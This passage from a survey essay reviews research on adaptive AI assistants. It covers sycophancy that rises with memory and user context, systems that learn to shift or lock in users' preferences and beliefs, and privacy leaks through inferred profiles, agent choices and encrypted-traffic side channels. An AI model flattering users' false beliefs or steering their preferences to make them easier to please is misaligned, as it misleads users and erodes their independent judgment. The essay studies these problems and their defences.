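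Occasionally varying the length of replies fixes this. If the system makes one reply in 20 long, then after 400 replies it has 20 reactions to long ones, about 18 of them favourable, and the mistake is obvious. If the guess had been right and long replies satisfied the user only half the time, the experiment would have meant one fewer satisfying reply in every 100. The system has to choose the long replies at random, because if it tried them only when the user seemed relaxed, the user's good mood could explain the result. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* also found that continuous random exploration was one of the two best remedies, along with steadily adding to the pool of things to recommend.

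An assistant can also ask, "Would you like more detail on questions like this?" One answer may be as informative as dozens of trials, although people don't always know what they will find useful. Asking is better when a random trial could do harm, for example by leaving out a medical warning to see whether the user minds.

Neither method reverses a shift in taste, because the user who went from wanting 200 words to wanting 333 will truthfully say that they like long replies and react well to them.

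### More context, more agreement

An overshoot matters more when the setting is how much the assistant agrees with the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models agree more with people they have information about. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask an assistant, sending about 90 messages each.

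The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all ten posters to be in the wrong, so a reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint at this. GPT-4o classified the replies and agreed with the majority of human annotators 81.5% of the time. Each model answered without context, with a student's chats, and with a memory profile that a model had condensed from those chats. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

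| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the student's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, shows that the increase isn't inevitable. Llama's result is the least reliable because the model produced gibberish with 38% of the students' chats, which the researchers had to exclude.

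Little of this sycophancy seems to come from learning what a particular person wants. Unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks, which contained no information about the student, still raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. In the two models they checked, Jain and colleagues detected no link between sycophancy and how well the model understood the student's personality. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize, which the researchers suspect may have mattered more than the profiles' contents.

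The students rated how closely the models' explanations of government policy matched their own views, on a four-point scale. Giving the models the students' chats made no significant difference overall. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its explanations matched the student's views by a quarter to half a point more than when it couldn't infer them at all. The study measured changes in the models' replies, but not in what the students believed or wanted.

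### What memory systems leave out

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) investigated why a short profile would increase agreement more than the conversations it came from. They used a benchmark called MIST, which has 598 questions on science, medicine and everyday morality. For each question, a language model invented a belief that would lead someone to a wrong answer. Two models then acted out a short conversation in which a user expresses that belief to an assistant.

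The tested model later gets the question with either the full conversation or a memory system's notes on it. MIST's sycophancy rate is the share of questions the model had answered correctly without context but now gets wrong by choosing the user's answer. The table shows the rates for GPT-5.2.

| What GPT-5.2 was given | Science and medicine | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
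| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

All five models tested had higher rates with memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. The increase on scientific questions was only a few points, so a stored misconception about chemistry rarely overrides what the model learned in training. Most people agree on the answers to the moral questions, but a model could reasonably use a note about someone's values to infer what that person wants to hear.

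The main problem is what the memory systems extract. Mem0 kept an average of 1.3 notes from each moral conversation, about 47 tokens in all, and took them from the user's messages. These notes include what the user believes but not the assistant's explanation of why it is wrong. When the simulated assistant argued against the user instead of supporting them, Mem0's rate on moral questions fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. Zep's fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, probably because its notes keep more of what the assistant said.

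Replacing the notes with prose summaries roughly halved sycophancy, and the length of the summaries had no consistent effect, so shortening the conversation isn't the problem in itself. How the conversation is labeled also matters. Presenting the full conversation to the model as stored memories raised the sycophancy rate on moral questions to 21.4%, from 12.6% with a minimal prompt.

Users can correct what the assistant remembers about them. When the simulated user admitted the mistake after the assistant's criticism, Mem0's rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9% and MemOS's from 31.0% to 5.8%. But people don't always say that they have changed their minds, and when they don't, the old belief may stay in memory.

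Memory can also fix the model's errors. In another version, where the user was right and the model had been wrong, notes from Mem0 or MemOS led the model to switch to the right answer on about 87% of moral questions. On scientific questions, notes from the three systems corrected 38% to 43% of wrong answers, while false notes from comparable conversations made only 4% to 9% of right answers wrong. This comparison somewhat overstates memory's benefit, because a model is easier to sway on questions it can't answer. Still, a developer who removed memory to prevent sycophancy would lose these corrections.

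Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies on Mem0. The first added a warning to the prompt that memories may contain opinions or misconceptions. The second made Mem0 take notes on the assistant's messages as well as the user's, and the third replaced the notes with a prose summary of both sides of the conversation. They separately tested how well the model recalled facts from long conversations.

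| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Sycophancy, morality | Recall of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.3% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning in the prompt | 2.4% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Notes on both sides | 2.2% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Prose summary | 1.3% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Even the summary had about twice the full conversation's rate on moral questions. The summary also could not reconcile new information with old, so the researchers expect it to get worse as a history grows. To get notes on both sides of the conversation, they relabelled the assistant's messages as the user's. The notes then often recorded a misconception and its correction as one confused opinion held by the user, so a better version would store who said what.

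### Sycophancy as ordinary updating

The warning was the only remedy that made recall worse, and the reason may be a general one. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a model which gives in to a user's false claim is revising its answer as it would for any new information in its context, but giving the claim more weight than the evidence deserves.

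Researchers took questions that two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) answered correctly. They added a statement supporting a plausible wrong answer and varied who made it. An apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, changed the models' answers far more often than the user did, though the user still had more influence than a neutral third party. The models were more likely to follow a source when the prompt gave it a better track record. When the user and a trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's.

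Telling the models that only an independent grader would see their answer made little difference to how much they agreed with the user. This suggests they weren't agreeing to please the user, since they should then have agreed less when the user couldn't see the answer. They might still have picked up the habit from training on people's approval, because the test shows only that the habit doesn't now depend on the user seeing the answer.

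Reducing sycophancy is difficult partly because it can also make models less receptive to credible sources. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, but it also adopted suggestions from credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Half of the suggestions were right, so adopting fewer of them doesn't necessarily make Opus more robust. Prompts that told models not to be sycophantic made them less likely to adopt suggestions from either users or credible sources.

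The researchers found a similar link inside two small open models. They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophantic answers and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and general abilities were largely unaffected, but the models became worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same. Repeating the original search with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours share only some of their weights.

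A developer testing a fix for sycophancy should therefore also measure its effect on useful updating. How much weight an adaptive system should give a user's claim also depends on the subject. Users know best whether they like short answers but are usually a poor source on drug interactions, so a blanket instruction to trust the user less would make the system worse at adapting to their preferences. Bensal and colleagues' results suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy without losing useful updating when the problem lies in the notes, since better notes both reduced sycophancy and improved recall.

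The argument covers only factual claims. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces excessive praise or moral validation. The agreement that Jain and colleagues measured is closer to moral validation, so it may need a different solution.

### Systems that change the preferences they serve

In the numerical model, the system changes the user's taste by accident. It could also learn to change it, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable.

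Many systems never learn to make users easier to predict, because their training doesn't connect a choice with its later effect on users. Krueger and colleagues built a small test of this. A program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable in the next round, and therefore easier to predict. Programs trained the ordinary way guessed zero, as intended. They then added an outer loop that trained several copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Some of these programs learned to make a worse guess in one round so that the next would be easier, even though the scoring hadn't changed.

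Companies that compare versions of an assistant and keep the one with the best long-term results are running something like that outer loop. Even if each version is trained only on single replies, this selection favours versions that make their users easier to please. As a fix, Krueger and colleagues proposed moving each learner between separate environments so that it can't benefit from changes it caused. This worked in the tiny tests but not in their simulated news recommender.

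Designing a system to optimise only for the short term doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose preferences respond to what they see. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed all users' preferences towards the same point. One that considered only the next click did so to a lesser degree. With random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

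The researchers propose checking for this before release. A model trained on past behaviour predicts how a new recommender would change people's preferences. The developer then estimates how much people would have enjoyed the same items if the recommender had not changed their preferences. In the earlier example, this means judging the 400-word replies by the standards of someone who still wants 200 words. A recommender trained to do well on this test avoided the manipulation and still kept its simulated users engaged. However, the method penalizes any unusual change, even a good one, such as a user coming to enjoy a difficult subject.

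*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that the obvious ways to decide which preferences should count fail. Its example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe in them. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his current preferences, but it also converts him, so each later one scores +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment and adds up the scores over more than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

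Using only Bob's initial preferences avoids this, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will feed him conspiracy theories forever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. The paper calls this "reward lock-in". A stored profile that nobody updates carries the same risk. A user who asked for simple explanations as a beginner might keep getting them for years.

The paper compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences count, such as their present, initial or final ones. All eight either permit influence that seems wrong or are so cautious that the system should often do nothing. The paper still leaves some room for optimism, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without first settling the philosophical questions. Asking the user now and then is probably enough for reply length, where the stakes are low, but it isn't enough for an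 assistant that can change what the user believes.

### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to beliefs. A model learns from what people think, repeats it to them, and then learns from them again. Users mistake the model for an independent source, so they count their own opinion twice, and each round makes everyone more confident.

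In their mathematical version, one AI and N − 1 people are all estimating the same unknown number. Each person regularly gets a fresh but imprecise measurement of it. The AI gives each person's stated belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight λ₂, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. Private evidence wins in the end, and everyone converges on the truth, if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1.

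Above that threshold, everyone is certain to settle on a false value. With 100 people, it is enough for both weights to exceed 0.1.

For a single user, N − 1 is 1, so the product of the two weights must exceed 1. This requires either the user to trust the assistant more than themselves or the assistant to trust the user more than itself. Under this model, a user who checks things elsewhere would be safe, but one who defers to an assistant that has memorized their opinions might not be. MIST shows how the double counting could start. A belief that a user mentioned in one chat can come back in a later one as the assistant's own answer, without the correction.

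*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by simulating users who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The more sycophantic the chatbot, the more often these users became over 99% sure of something false. A chatbot that made things up regardless of the user's views also caused some of this false certainty, but one that made things up to agree with the user caused more.

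Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 agents, all instances of the small model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents repeatedly consulted an authority without knowing that it got its opinions from the group. After 200 rounds, the group had converged on an extreme position on each of the four topics. This is weak evidence about people because the agents were all copies of one model, and that model may be more easily led than a person.

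Qiu and colleagues found mixed evidence from real users. In WildChat, they measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in people's messages to ChatGPT. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. It also tended to turn downwards when a new version of the model arrived, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed the most active users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant. They don't know why the drops happened, and they call for randomized trials.

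*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which followed users in WildChat and in Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs, also gives little support for a general narrowing of what users ask for. Copilot users asked for fewer kinds of help over time, while WildChat's less active users asked for more kinds. Most changes in what people used the chatbots for were small, and they rarely matched across the two datasets.

### Trials with people

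The closest thing to a direct test is a Google DeepMind trial, reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile drawn from a long survey for another, and no personal information for the third.

People noticed the personalization, but it had little effect on how they saw the chatbot. They felt closer to it each day and found it more useful and competent, by about the same amount in all three groups. The number of personal details people shared did grow slightly faster in the group with memory than in the group without personalization. That could strengthen the cycle, because each detail gives the system more to adapt to. But the effect was very small, and this was one of many exploratory comparisons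 that the researchers didn't correct for multiple testing.

After the first session, people in both personalized groups were less inclined to follow the advice. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so the instruction to personalize may have caused this. Five days is too short to show whether anyone's tastes would change.

Longer trials show that people's preferences can change even when the assistant doesn't adapt. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot ended up 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring it over friends and family for personal advice. They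 were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with others. The study found no significant effect on intellectual humility.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Many of those who chose it said it understood them best. A system that learned from such choices would become more agreeable for most people, which corresponds to a g above 1 in the numerical model.

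In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to follow 981 people who talked to an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. Participants' preferences shifted from other people towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. In two shorter experiments, talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one again, even if they had originally asked for a human. The researchers call this path dependence, meaning that past experience steers later choices.

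These trials are about whom people turn to, not how long or warm they like answers to be. The table groups the steps of the cycle by who took part in the research.

| Step | Shown in models or simulations | Shown in people |
|---|---|---|
| The system leans too far towards the user | Yes, for most models tested with memory | People's choices would often reward it |
| The user moves towards what they get | Assumed in the simulations | Yes, for wording and for whom they ask for advice |
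| The system follows the user's new preference | Sometimes; models often miss changes that users don't state | Not tested |
| The steps repeat and the shift grows | Yes, in simulations | Not tested |

No published trial appears to have followed the whole cycle in people. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), most methods for testing and training language models treat users' preferences as fixed, so they wouldn't detect a shift. A suitable trial would randomly assign people to an adaptive or a fixed assistant for several months. At the start and the end, everyone would choose between the same unlabelled replies, some longer, warmer or more agreeable than others. If the adaptive group's tastes had shifted more, the adaptation would be the cause. Qiu and colleagues note that AI companies are best placed to run such experiments. Outside researchers could try something similar with a browser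 extension that rewrites a chatbot's replies.

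## What inferred profiles reveal, and to whom

An assistant needs information about a user to tailor its replies, and other people can often learn some of it. The company running the assistant can read the chats. Someone who receives an email the assistant wrote, or who watches its encrypted traffic, sees much less but can still infer something about the user.

### Why removing names isn't enough

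Deleting names, addresses and phone numbers from a conversation still leaves many clues about the writer. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models could use such clues in ordinary online comments to guess where people lived, what they earned and other traits. In one example, a writer complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and the model infers that they live in Melbourne, which is known for the manoeuvre. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that models seldom refuse such requests, because guessing where a writer lives looks harmless. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) warns that criminals could use models to profile people automatically and write scams tailored to each victim.

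People tell a chatbot more than they post in public. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) tested how much a single chat reveals. They took 240 profiles from a US national health survey and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play each person discussing their mental health with GPT-5.4. They instructed Claude to treat personal information as private and keep sensitive matters vague. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript without the profile and tried to infer 21 attributes, such as age, occupation and counselling history. It had up to three guesses for each attribute and guessed an average of nine attributes per chat.

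| Result | First guess | Any of three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, among attributes it guessed | 76.5% | 94.3% |
| Average recovered per chat, out of 21 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| Most recovered from one chat, out of 21 | 11 | 15 |

The first-guess figures are more meaningful than the three-guess figures, because one attribute, a measure of psychological distress, has only three possible values, so three guesses always include the right one. The results also mix inferences with facts the simulated user stated outright, as people often state their age or marital status.

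Short chats were not much safer. The number of messages explained only about 4% of the variation in how many attributes GPT-5.4 could guess.

To check whether the simulated chats were realistic, Wang and colleagues compared them with transcripts of real counselling sessions. The model found evidence for about nine attributes in each, but the attributes differed. It could guess how depressed the person was in 86% of the simulated chats and 27% of the real sessions, and their sex in 25% of the simulated chats and 86% of the real sessions. Real conversations may therefore reveal less about mental health than the study suggests, and more of the everyday detail that helps to identify someone.

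The chat that revealed 15 attributes was with a simulated 43-year-old woman who treated patients in a hospital, lived with her husband and child, and had anxiety and depression. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she lives in a city with 500,000 women. If one in 70 of them is 43, one in 50 of those treats patients, and half of those live with a child, only about 70 women fit. A colleague could probably identify her from one more detail. A stranger would need to know the city and have a list of people to compare her with. GPT-5.4 inferred even the region of the country in only one of the 240 chats, but an account or internet address often reveals a user's location.

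### The provider and its advertisers

The provider already has the chats, any stored notes and the account they belong to. OpenAI's policy has been to erase deleted chats within 30 days, but from May to September 2025 a US court made it preserve such chats as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit brought by the New York Times.

A system could instead compute a profile for a single reply and then discard it, leaving no stored profile that could become outdated or that a hacker could steal. But a provider that keeps the chats can compute the profile again, much as GPT-5.4 did from single transcripts, so discarding it adds little protection unless the provider also deletes the chats.

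Keeping a summary and discarding the chats gives more protection. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers replaced users' histories with summaries of key facts. Attackers then recovered 64% to 76% fewer of the secret strings that the researchers had planted in the text, and the assistant remembered almost as much of what it needed. A summary can therefore protect a password that a user once pasted in, but not the fact that the user has diabetes if the summary is meant to record it.

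Advertising gives a provider a reason to infer more about its users. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads and posts they see, starting that December in most countries. It said it would not use conversations about topics such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation to choose ads. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on the free and Go plans. It promised not to show people's conversations to advertisers or sell them users' data. It also promised to let users turn off personalized ads and to keep ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics. Either company may have changed its rules since.

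An ad system that excludes sensitive topics can still reach sensitive conclusions. For example, it could learn that people who ask for low-salt recipes often buy blood pressure monitors, without labelling their chats as health-related.

An advertiser can also learn what has been inferred about a user without seeing any chats. Suppose a shop pays to reach people who seem to be expecting a baby, and a user clicks on its ad and buys a lamp. If the shop can tell which ad brought the customer, it learns that the person whose name and address are on the order is probably expecting a baby. Whether this can happen depends on how narrowly the provider lets advertisers choose their audience.

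### What an assistant's messages give away

Assistants increasingly write to other people on a user's behalf. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether those messages reveal private facts that the recipient doesn't need. They gave an assistant memories about an invented user, including three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or financial trouble. The assistant then answered a routine message about a hotel, a journey, a meal or a meeting. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, played a curious recipient who saw only the reply and guessed private facts about the user.

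The researchers counted only cases where the assistant could complete the task without using the sensitive records. They generated five replies for each case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the attribute. To allow for lucky guesses, they subtracted the rate at which the recipient guessed the attribute correctly when the assistant had no sensitive records. The table shows how often the replies named the attribute and how often the recipient's first guess was right. In half of the tests, the assistant had instructions not to overshare.

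| Model | Named, no privacy instruction | Guessed, no privacy instruction | Named, with instruction | Guessed, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

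Most of the hints came from attempts to be helpful. An assistant booking a hotel for a user with diabetes might request a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, though nobody asked for either. If the request goes to a colleague organizing a work trip, that colleague learns about the diabetes.

Some of the replies counted as hints almost name the attribute, because the benchmark counts an attribute as named only if the reply contains a word from a short list. The list for type 1 diabetes doesn't include "insulin", so a reply that mentions carrying insulin on a flight counts as a hint. The list for Judaism similarly leaves out "kosher". The difference between naming and hinting is therefore smaller than it appears in the table, though the overall leak is no smaller. The benchmark also counts the worst of five replies, which makes the rates higher than they would be for a single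 email.

Raising GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort made it name the attribute less often but did little to stop the recipient from guessing it. Without the privacy instruction, going from low to high effort reduced the share of cases in which the model named the attribute from 18.1% to 4.9%, but the recipient's first guess was still right 35.4% of the time, down from 42.2%. With the instruction, the recipient guessed about as accurately at high effort as at low. Removing the name of the condition from the stored records also made almost no difference, because GPT-6.1 Sol could still infer the condition from a list of supplies.

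### What an agent's choices give away

An agent can reveal its user's preferences even if every message it sends looks harmless. Suppose a caterer notices that a client's agent always chooses vegetarian food when nobody has specified a diet. One such choice could be chance, but several in different situations suggest that the agent has a note about the client's diet.

Li and colleagues measured how much an outsider could learn about an agent's user from the agent's choices. The outsider could send the agent ordinary requests, such as asking it to choose a restaurant, but couldn't see its memory or ask about it. The researchers compared the outsider's conclusions with the information about the user that the agent had been using, and scored them from 0 to 1, penalizing both missed facts and false claims. Their method scored 0.619 across four benchmarks and three memory systems, while the best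 earlier method scored 0.100. Nearly all the information came from comparing choices across several requests, and the agent's first reply alone revealed almost nothing.

They also tested commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, where their method scored 0.500 and the best alternative 0.180. This test used only 20 facts per service, all of which the service had definitely kept. Forgetting can be a strong protection. OpenClaw, a personal agent they tested separately, kept only 28 of 206 facts about its invented users. But in the 25 cases they tested further, its first reply already reflected the fact it had kept.

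The users in the commercial tests were also invented, and a real caterer may have neither the patience nor the motive to study a client's agent. An insurer or a landlord might do so, particularly if software could study the agent for them.

An agent that builds a profile for one request and then deletes it can leak in the same way, because the method relies only on how the profile affects the agent's choices and never reads the stored profile.

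Li and colleagues tried three defences. Two of them check each reply before the agent sends it. One left about 65% of the original leak and the other about 90%, because a series of individually harmless replies can still be revealing. The strongest defence compares the agent's choice with the one it would have made for an anonymous user, and withholds choices once the differences add up to too much evidence. It cut the score from roughly 0.49 with no defence to 0.187 on the same test cases.

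The strongest defence also made agents less useful. With it, they scored between 9% and 34% lower on the benchmarks' measures of task performance than with the weakest defence. None of the strictness settings the researchers tried both stopped the leak and kept the undefended agent's performance.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

An internet provider, a government or whoever runs a café's wifi can record the encrypted messages between a user and a chatbot. Encryption hides the text but not its length or timing. Chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, so an observer sees a long sequence of message sizes and delays that depends on the answer's content. Engineers call this kind of leak a side channel.

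McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether encrypted traffic reveals a chat's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times to 28 models, and mixed in up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained software to pick out the money-laundering chats from the encrypted traffic. The software scored above 98% for 17 of the models, on a measure where 100% means perfect separation.

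A real eavesdropper would be looking for much rarer conversations, so the researchers estimated how the software would perform if only about one conversation in 10,000 was on the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that it could catch at least 5% to 20% of the target conversations without any false alarms.

That projection goes well beyond the data. Even if the software had raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in 3,900 (the usual 95% limit). At that rate, 10,000 innocent conversations would produce 2.6 false alarms for every 0.2 correct ones, so more than nine in ten of the people it flagged could be innocent, and an inaccurate attack might harm them more than an accurate one.

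McDonald and Bar Or warned providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixed the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October, while some other companies declined or didn't respond. OpenAI and Microsoft now add meaningless text of random length to each piece of an answer. The table shows how well three defences worked for GPT-4o mini, one of the hardest models to protect.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Main drawback |
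|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | Doesn't hide timing |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | The answer appears in bursts |
| Sending fake pieces in between | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

The reductions look small, but McDonald and Bar Or think the random text is probably enough to make the attack impractical with current methods. For most other models, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk.

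In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct whole conversations with medical and legal assistants from encrypted traffic. They recovered about 70% of the information on average, despite the defences in place. They examined seven common ways of building a chatbot, and only one was fully defended. The reconstructions are approximate, and the eavesdropper needs access to the same app to collect examples of similar chats. A general chatbot would probably be harder to attack than a medical questionnaire, which has a limited range of likely answers.

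### Does thinking time leak too?

Adaptive models tend to think longest about the hardest questions, as *Learning When to Think* (2026) also found, so an observer can partly infer how hard a question is from how long the answer takes. *ODAR* (2026) simulated 10,000 questions to a system that adjusts its effort in a similar way. The system answered 41% of them within about three seconds and took over a minute on 24%. An observer who could sort the questions into fast, medium and slow would get about 1.5 bits of information from each, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question.

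The time a chatbot takes to answer can reveal private information about a user if its thinking level depends on that information. Otherwise, a long wait may show only that the question was hard for the chatbot, which is rarely damaging. While ChatGPT was sending sensitive conversations to reasoning models, an unusually long wait after a short message could have suggested that the user was distressed. The later switch to a faster model would have weakened any such signal. If an assistant set its thinking level from a profile of the user, the time it took to answer a standard question could reveal part of that profile.

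Nobody appears to have measured how much thinking time alone reveals. The closest result comes from *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), which recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models and trained software to tell six kinds of request apart, such as summaries, code and mathematics. The software was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Timing differed between the categories, but the researchers couldn't separate the time the model spent writing from server and network delays. The test also used only ten prompts per category, so the software may partly have learned to recognize particular prompts.

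Other work shows that the total time an answer takes can reveal its length. McDonald and Bar Or describe an earlier attack that used this link to work out which language a model was translating into. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports that a program running on the same machine as a model could estimate the length of the model's answers and often tell whether the model had refused a request.

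There is also some evidence that thinking time would be hard to isolate. According to *SkillWatermark* (2026), an observer can't tell from encrypted traffic alone where the reasoning stops and the answer starts. If the app sends the reasoning as the model writes it, long reasoning with a short answer would look much like short reasoning with a long answer. Thinking time may be easier to measure if the app sends nothing until the answer begins.

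Hiding differences in response time requires delaying the fast answers. If the system in *ODAR* waited until at least ten seconds after each question to answer, its quick answers would be harder to tell from the medium ones, but 41% of questions would take seven or eight seconds longer than necessary.

### The better the fit, the more it discloses

Bayes' rule also describes what an outsider can learn from an agent's choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent picks a vegetarian restaurant 90% of the time for vegetarians and 20% of the time for everyone else. Each vegetarian choice then multiplies the odds that the user is vegetarian by 4.5. If the agent knew less about its user, or used less of what it knew, it might pick one for vegetarians only half the time, and its choices would then reveal less.

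| Vegetarian choices in a row | Chance the user is vegetarian, close fit | Chance the user is vegetarian, loose fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 19% | 12% |
| 2 | 52% | 25% |
| 3 | 83% | 45% |

The loosely fitted agent reveals less because it gets dinner wrong half the time. (As with the terse messages, linked choices count for less. If the only good restaurant nearby is vegetarian, three visits reveal no more than one.)

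An agent can sometimes avoid this trade-off. If it always chose restaurants that serve both meat and good vegetarian food, whoever it was booking for, everyone could eat well and its choices would reveal nothing about their diet. Similarly, Huang and colleagues suggest that the assistant booking the hotel could ask whether the room has a fridge without mentioning medicine. In their test, GPT-6.1 Sol met the user's stated requirements almost as often with the privacy instruction (94.8% of cases) as without it (95.1%). But that measure covers only stated requirements, so it wouldn't fall if the instruction made the assistant stop asking for the fridge.

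Another defence is to give the assistant only the memories it needs for the task. It can't leak a memory it doesn't receive, but a filter has to decide which memories are relevant. Feng and colleagues found that models already often fail to use a health preference they can recall, and a strict filter would make such failures more common.

Users can also disguise their own writing. Yan and colleagues propose a method that finds the words that most help a model guess a private trait and rewrites them. It then adds a short string of text, found by trial and error, that makes the model refuse to guess. On open models, the two steps together cut correct guesses from about 50% to below 5%. The second step needs access to the probabilities a model assigns to each token, so only the rewriting can be used with closed models. The method is designed for text that people post online. In a chat, it may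 remove clues the assistant needs, such as those showing that a question about a drug comes from a doctor.

Reasoning makes private details harder to protect, because a model may include them in its reasoning even if it leaves them out of the answer. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that most of the models it tested leaked far more personal data with reasoning on, and two of them leaked it over 90% of the time. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) instructed models to replace personal data with placeholders while they reasoned, but most did so less than 1% of the time. Forcing the reasoning to be anonymous made the models significantly less useful. Leaks in the reasoning matter most when an app displays it or a developer logs it, though models sometimes also copy parts of it into the answer by mistake.

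Huang and colleagues recommend that an assistant explain the risk and ask the user before it sends a revealing message. This leaves the choice to the person it affects, but interrupts them. It also works only if the assistant notices that the message is revealing, and GPT-6.1 Sol often included revealing hints even when instructed not to overshare.

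## Controls and legal rights over what is inferred

Users can correct a wrong inference only if they know the assistant has made it. Chat products now show users some of the information stored about them, but not the guesses that shape a single reply. The law gives people some rights over both, though lawmakers did not write it with settings such as tone or thinking time in mind.

### What users want

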